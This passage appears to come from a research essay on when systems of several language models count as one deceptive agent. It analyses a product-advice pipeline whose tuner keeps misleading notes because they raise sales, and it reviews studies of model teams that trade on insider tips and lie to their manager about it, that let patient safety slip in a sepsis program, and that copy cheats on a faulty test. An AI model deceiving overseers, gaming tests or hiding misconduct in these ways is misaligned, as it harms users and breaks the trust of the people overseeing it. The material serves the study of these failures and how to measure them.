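In case (d), the calls have the same rewards as in scheme (b), but an automated tuning process has chosen them. The process compares scheme (b) with an alternative that rewards the reader for accurate notes and the writer for accurate advice. The alternative leads to honest advice and 0.8 purchases per product. The process keeps scheme (b) because it leads to more purchases, 1.0 per product.

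Neither call's behavior has changed, nor have its rewards, so neither deceives anyone. But the diagram now has another decision, the choice of scheme, with purchases as its utility. The tuner would choose the other scheme if each purchase cost the operator money, so it passes the test for an agent. It also intends the purchases of faulty products, because the accurate scheme would sell just as well if users were certain to buy those products anyway.

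The tuner does not believe that a faulty product is sound, because it would have no reason to change its choice if it observed the fault. It therefore meets all three conditions and deceives the user, even though it writes none of the advice.

A diagram of a single request would show only the reader and the writer, not the tuner's role. A merged player that includes the tuner and earns 1 per purchase gives the right answer for the whole system, but the same merged model was wrong for scheme (b) alone. The modeler therefore has to find out why the operator uses the scheme. The extra sales are a side effect if an engineer chose it because short notes are cheaper to process, but not if the engineer would have dropped it had it not raised sales.

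### Must the deceiver believe the claim is false?

Sahbane and colleagues require only that the deceiver not believe the claim, whereas in everyday use a deceiver usually believes it is false. Requiring this stricter condition changes many of the verdicts. The result depends on whether we test for belief with the behavioral definition or by asking whether the player has observed evidence of the fault.

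| Case | Deceiver does not believe the product is sound | Deceiver believes it is faulty, judged by behavior | Deceiver has seen evidence of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), writer ignores warnings | Writer | Nobody | Writer |
| (a), reader never warns | Reader | Nobody | Reader |
| (b) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| (c), writer follows notes | Reader | Nobody | Reader |
| (d) | Tuner | Nobody | Nobody |

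No player counts as a deceiver under the behavioral version of the strict condition. In this version, a player believes that a product is faulty only if it acts differently than it would if the product were sound. The reader that never warns writes the same note for every product, so its behavior doesn't show what it saw. The signaler in the war game also always acts the same way. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this standard it doesn't believe that it is weak, even though it observes its own type.

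A deceiver whose behavior varies with the truth would still meet the condition. In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, a deceptive player who sees a 0 reports a 1, and one who sees a 1 reports a 2, so the player's reports show that it distinguishes the numbers. Likewise, a reader that described faulty products as "clear, no concerns at all" and sound ones as "clear" would count as a deceiver if this wording helped to sell the faulty ones. It seems odd that a reader could avoid counting as a deceiver by describing every product in the same words.

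Merging can also create a deceiver under the behavioral version. In the first equilibrium of scheme (a), the reader's notes distinguish faulty products from sound ones, but only the writer intends the purchases, so neither call alone meets all the conditions. A merged player whose answer includes both the note and the advice meets them all, because it intends the purchase and acts differently when a product is faulty, by writing a warning that nobody heeds. If the modeler's coarse answer included only the advice, the merged player would no longer count as a deceiver.

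The verdict on the tuner in case (d) is even less stable. If the tuner knew that a product was sound, both schemes would sell that product equally well. The table assumes that the tuner keeps scheme (b) in a tie. If it broke ties in favor of accurate notes instead, it would count under the behavioral test as believing that every product is faulty, including the sound ones.

Judging each player by what it has observed avoids these oddities and gives sensible verdicts on the two calls. But it clears the tuner of deception, because the tuner observes only sales figures. An operator could exploit this by keeping whatever chooses the rewards from learning which products are faulty.

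The weaker condition covers the tuner, but it also covers cases that hardly seem deceptive. Suppose a user already falsely believes that a product is sound, and a banner offering free delivery persuades them to buy it. A marketing program that chose the banner to raise sales, and has no information about the product, meets all three conditions. It intentionally caused the purchase. It did nothing to cause the false belief, but the definition does not require that. The weaker condition is less suitable for assigning blame, but it is probably still the better choice for monitoring a pipeline, because missing a tuner does more harm than a false alarm about a banner.

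### Companies and other groups

When one person in a company knows the facts and another makes its public statements, the main concern is blame. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes a company in which one employee certifies to a US government agency that no conflict of interest exists, while another knows about a conflict but not about the certification. As in scheme (b), the statement is false and part of the organization has the facts, but nobody intends to mislead.

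US courts have sometimes combined what a company's employees know and attributed it all to the company, but they have generally refused to infer intent by combining what employees innocently knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. But to find that the bank acted willfully, the jury had to find either that an employee had acted willfully or that the organization had been flagrantly indifferent.

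Another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2010), rejected even pooled knowledge as proof under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. It reasoned that pooling could turn a communication failure into a knowing false claim. But it held that a company may be liable for a structure that kept it from learning the facts, if this amounts to deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. An operator that let a tuner stop the reader from passing on what it found might face a similar argument.

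Lawyers disagree about how much the doctrine matters. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes it as widely adopted, though courts use it sparingly. Nyquist and colleagues see at most a limited role for it in crimes that require an intent to break the law. They also report that Justice Department officials moved away from such theories in 2025, saying prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual.

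Philosophers disagree about group belief and group intention. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, quotes Jennifer Lackey's definition that a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive about it. Lackey ties a group's beliefs to those of a significant share of its decision-making members. On a rival view, a group believes whatever its members jointly accept. Lackey objects that the directors of a tobacco company could then vote to accept that smoking is safe, and the company would no longer be lying when it said so. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that this objection is not decisive.

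Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, raises a problem about intention. A drug company's spokesperson sincerely guesses that a pill is safe even if someone tampers with its coating, while most of the board knows from confidential tests that it isn't. On Lackey's account, the company has asserted something it does not believe. But if a group intends only what its members intend, the company did not intend to deceive and therefore did not lie. Hyska then supposes that an executive kept the spokesperson uninformed on purpose, much as the tuner does with the writer. Calling this innocent would make it too easy for groups to avoid responsibility. The company might still count as intending to deceive on accounts that locate intention in the workings of the group as a whole, but Hyska doubts that Lackey can adopt them consistently.

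Hormio puts less weight on what the spokesperson intends. An honest statement by an organized group should not conflict with what the group knows, unless the group can give a coherent reason. A group can therefore lie through a sincere spokesperson. If a pipeline counted as such a group, its advice in scheme (b) would not meet this standard of honesty, because the advice contradicts the test report the reader has seen.

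## Do real systems of several models behave like one agent?

Researchers can run a team of language models thousands of times and then give the same task to one model alone, whereas courts and philosophers have to judge a group by what it happened to do. Several research groups ran this comparison in 2026 and found that a team often behaves differently from a single model. This difference doesn't settle whether the team is one agent in the causal sense. That depends on whether modeling the team as a single player with one utility correctly predicts how it responds to changes, which only interventions can show. A team could lie twice as often as a lone model and still respond to every change as one player would.

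### Insider trading, alone and in a team

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places models in a simulated investment firm. Public analysis recommends holding a company's stock, but a colleague reveals that the company is about to merge. The model decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager, and answers the manager's question about whether it knew of the merger. A single model does all of this alone, while a team divides the work among three copies of the model: one gathers information, one recommends a strategy, and one makes the decision and writes the report. Each copy sees what the earlier ones wrote.

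The experiment tested every combination of seven open-weight models, four system prompts and five kinds of pressure. Each combination was run 100 times with a lone model and 100 times with a team, for 14,000 runs of each type. Another model judged the results, counting a report as deceptive if it left out the tip and a reply as deceptive if it dodged the manager's question. A human who checked 700 runs agreed with every judgment.

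| | Lone model | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among runs with a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked, among runs with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The last row is the product of the other three. If teams had traded as often as they did but hidden each trade as often as lone models did, their figure in that row would have been 0.682 × 0.908 × 0.965, or 59.8%. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from more insider trades rather than more lying about each trade.

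Persistent deception was more common in teams than in lone models under every system prompt. With a prompt that forbids insider trading and requires honesty, the rate was 7% for lone models and 37% for teams. With a "ruthless" prompt that encourages lying and lawbreaking, the rates were 60% and 83%.

A modeler who used a lone model's behavior to forecast the team's would have been badly wrong. But the merged player in a diagram differs from one call to the model, because it has whatever utility the modeler proposes. A merged player that valued profit highly enough would trade on the tip as often as the teams did, and so would three separate players who all valued profit.

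Some transcripts look like the work of a single agent. In one run, three copies of Gemma 3 27B privately agreed to deny knowledge of the merger, then told the manager matching stories. But the copies could read one another's messages, so a model that goes along with the conversation could produce the same agreement.

The pressure conditions are more informative because some of them change the consequences of trading. Lone models traded in 45.4% of runs when the scenario described detection as unlikely, and in 22.1% when it described detection as likely. For teams, the figures were 67.5% and 61.5%. A player that weighed profit against the risk of getting caught should trade less when detection is likely, and the drop was much larger for lone models than for teams. The teams' small drop doesn't rule out a merged player, since one that cared little about getting caught would also barely respond.

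The comparison also changes more than the number of agents. The team version divides the job into roles, adds discussion of the tip before the decision, and lets members coordinate before they answer the manager. Running one model through the same steps in a single conversation would show how much of the gap comes from using several agents. The order of communication seems to matter less than the switch from one model to a team. When Llama 3.1 8B faced a threat to the firm's survival, the rate of persistent deception was 24% for the lone model, 85% for a team working in sequence and 78% for a team in open discussion.

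Onyame and colleagues then trained the models in two stages on general examples of honesty, which cut the teams' persistent deception from 62% to 15%. They trained all three members, so the result doesn't show whether training only the decision-making member would have been enough.

### When nobody checks the whole system

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders. All nine team members ran on the same model and worked toward the same stated goals, so the team is a favorable case for modeling agents with a shared utility. The manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each coder.

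In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients. The average cost is then at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445, so no program can meet both goals.

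On the sepsis task, teams gave up far more safety than single agents did with most of the models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. An engineer therefore can't predict from one task how a team will compare with a single agent on another.

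Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. They used a model to label whether any agent in each transcript tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Agents that noticed a problem outside their own module sometimes ignored it, explained it away, or left it to someone else. Across all models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 points higher for single agents than for teams, and this gap fell to 3.9 points in a regression that controlled for the three behaviors.

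The same regression measured how much several changes to the team helped:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Part explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any file. Making every coder personally responsible did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The written specification hardly affected testing, so it probably helped by making each coder more cautious.

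In a MAID, appointing a safety lead changes a utility, gives the lead an information link from the test of the complete program, and adds a decision about whether to change other coders' modules. A single player that cared about safety, even a forgetful one, would have planned for some part of itself to run that test. The ordinary teams often didn't, so the best joint plan is a poor forecast of what they do.

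This explanation has weaker support than the gap itself. Srinivasan and colleagues chose how to organize each team, but they did not control which agents ran tests, so the regression could reflect some other difference between runs. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

In many products, each agent works for a different user, so the agents' goals differ. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of such agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. Its 77 scenarios cover four things users compete for: a computing budget, clinic appointments, a group order or booking, and the last places in a software release. The coordinator resembles a merged player whose utility combines all the users' interests.

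Teams did worse than the coordinator on average in all four settings. In the computing setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In the software setting, teams reached 81% and the coordinator 92%.

The reasons varied. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as computing teams grew from four users to sixteen. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they were given a lead that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value.

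In group orders, the agent that placed the order often lacked information it needed. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone sent the request to the ordering agent in 94–99% of completed team runs, but that agent had it in its context in only 47–67% of them. When it did, the order met the request 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% when it didn't. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of Opus 5's failed cases, 73.1% met the request with this block and 45.5% without it. A modeler would probably have drawn an information link from the message to the order with or without the block, but the link was unreliable until the platform enforced it.

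Missing information explains less of the failure at the clinic. Opus 5's teams failed to book many of the patients whose details arrived over several calls in time, but in 57% of those failures the agent handling the patient already had every relevant fact. Stricter instructions about booking raised the teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A real coordinator therefore falls short of a diagram's ideal merged player, which always chooses the best available policy, so comparing a team with a coordinator means comparing two imperfect systems.

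### Measuring coordination in a group

Some researchers measure the group directly. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess whole numbers that should add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react to "too low" the same way, the total overshoots, so they do better by taking on different roles.

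One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's total error predicts its own next value with how well the separate guesses predict it:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here *V* is the group's error, *X*<sub>k</sub> is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A positive *S* means that the group's state carries information about its future, called synergy, that the individual guesses, taken one at a time, do not account for.

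Riedl randomly assigned groups of agents to three kinds of prompt. Groups with only the basic instructions showed synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. Also telling the agents to consider what the others might do led them to complement one another in pursuing the target. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) discusses these results and concludes that performance improves only when agents are both aligned and different from one another.

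However, synergy doesn't require a goal. Suppose two switches, each up or down at random, control a lamp that is on when exactly one switch is up. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both settles it. This is synergy, yet the switches have no goal and are not an agent. Riedl's experiment shows that prompts can change how a group coordinates, but it doesn't compare groups with single agents, and the measure isn't meant to show causal direction beyond the order of events.

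*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why individual behavior alone doesn't predict how a group performs. Each group of nine agents could finish eight jobs only if at least six agents chose option A and at least two chose option B. The agents in a group saw either the same number in their prompts or nine different numbers. The two conditions used exactly the same prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. Agents chose A almost equally often, in 160 and 158 of 216 cases. But more groups had a workable mixture when their agents saw different numbers, and nine of those 24 groups finished every job. Copies that choose alike do badly in this task because it requires different choices, although they do well in the layout game, where choices must match.

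### Changing one input

The most controlled experiments change one thing that an agent sees and observe what it does next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments, with 20,111 agents from six models. The agents worked on programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could pass that test only by writing code to fit it, which their instructions forbade.

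In the first round, before agents in teams had seen any of their teammates' work, 33% of them cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to the prompt rather than to working in a team. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

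Later experiments did find that teammates influenced whether an agent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In networks of 256 agents, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

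These experiments show that one agent's output changes what another does, but not that the group pursues passing grades as a single agent would, since a habit can spread by imitation. Most of Vaid's agents kept copying a cheat after seeing the label "rejected". This doesn't rule out that they were seeking acceptance, because honest code also failed the faulty test, so they had little to lose by copying. To separate imitation from a shared goal, an experimenter could make honest code pass and see whether agents still copied the cheat.

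### An intervention test for a pipeline

Jørgensen and colleagues ask in an appendix when a group of language-model agents, each with its own prompt and context, acts like one agent with a coherent goal. They propose combining their framework with existing measures of how goal-directed a single model is, but report no experiments on language models.

For systems that learn, they suggest a "meta-game" in which each complete trained policy is one option. This would suit a small pipeline. An operator with three versions of the reader and three of the writer could run all nine combinations, record each call's reward, and check whether the pipeline settles on the combination a single player would choose.

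A fuller test would change what one component earns and let the rest adapt. Take the version of the product pipeline in which the reader loses 0.1 for each warning and the writer earns 1 for correct advice. The logs show that it recommends every product, and an engineer suspects that it acts as one agent pursuing sales. The test has five steps:

1. Write down the rival models and their utilities before collecting data, because some utility will fit any behavior in hindsight.
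2. Find changes for which the models predict different results.
3. Make one of these changes, and decide which components may learn about it.
4. Retrain those components, or describe the change in their prompts, until their behavior settles.
5. Compare the results with each model's predictions, and repeat with another change.

The table shows the share of products that each model predicts the pipeline will recommend.

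| Change | Separate players | One player, sum of the two scores | One player, paid per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| The reader earns a bonus of 0.3 for each warning about a faulty product | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Each purchase costs the operator 1 instead of earning it 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The existing logs rule out the player with the summed scores. If the pipeline recommends 80% of products after the first change and 100% after the second, the results favor separate players. If it recommends 100% after the first change and none after the second, they favor one player pursuing sales.

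The third step affects the answer. If the automated tuner from the previous section chose the rewards and could run again after purchases became costly, it would switch to rewarding accurate notes. The pipeline would then recommend 80% of products even though neither call pursues sales. The engineer should therefore run the test once with the tuner fixed and once with it free to respond.

Repeating each change while only one call can adapt also helps. If the bonus makes the reader write warnings but a frozen writer ignores them, the advice stays the same until the writer can adapt too. The engineer couldn't tell from the final output alone that the reader had changed, so they should also record the notes.

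### Confounds and cost

Vaid's first result shows how easily the effect of a sentence in a prompt can look like an effect of teamwork. If the engineer announces the bonus in a prompt, the control runs should include a notice with nearly the same wording but no change in reward. If the two calls share weights, retraining the reader also changes the writer, and the engineer could mistake that side effect for the writer adapting.

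A component may also fail to respond because it lacks the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. It tests an agent's abilities first, then changes the environment in controlled ways, including some that keep the task equally hard. In the product pipeline, the engineer could first give the writer a clear warning, tell it to be accurate, and check that it advises against buying. Otherwise, a writer that misunderstands warnings could look like one that ignores them to make sales.

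For a pipeline of two short calls, running the test takes little compute, and retraining probably takes most of the total. Testing a large team takes much more. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or roughly 46 million per scenario. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between success rates of 70% and 85%, an engineer needs about 120 independent runs of each version, or about 5.5 billion tokens per version at that average.

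As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on a team of language models. The closest example is a voting simulation in which Jørgensen and colleagues compared a merged model's predictions with the results of interventions, but they simulated the citizens with equations, not language models. Experiments on language models have included interventions, but in none of them did researchers specify a merged utility in advance and compare its predictions with those of a split model.

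Existing data could support part of the test. Onyame and colleagues combined four prompts with five kinds of pressure, giving 20 conditions. An analyst could fit a merged utility to the teams' trades in 15 conditions, use it to predict the trades in the other five, and do the same with a three-player model. But all three members of a team always had the same system prompt, so the data can't show what happens when only one member's instructions change. New runs that gave the ethical prompt only to the member that makes the decision would help test this.
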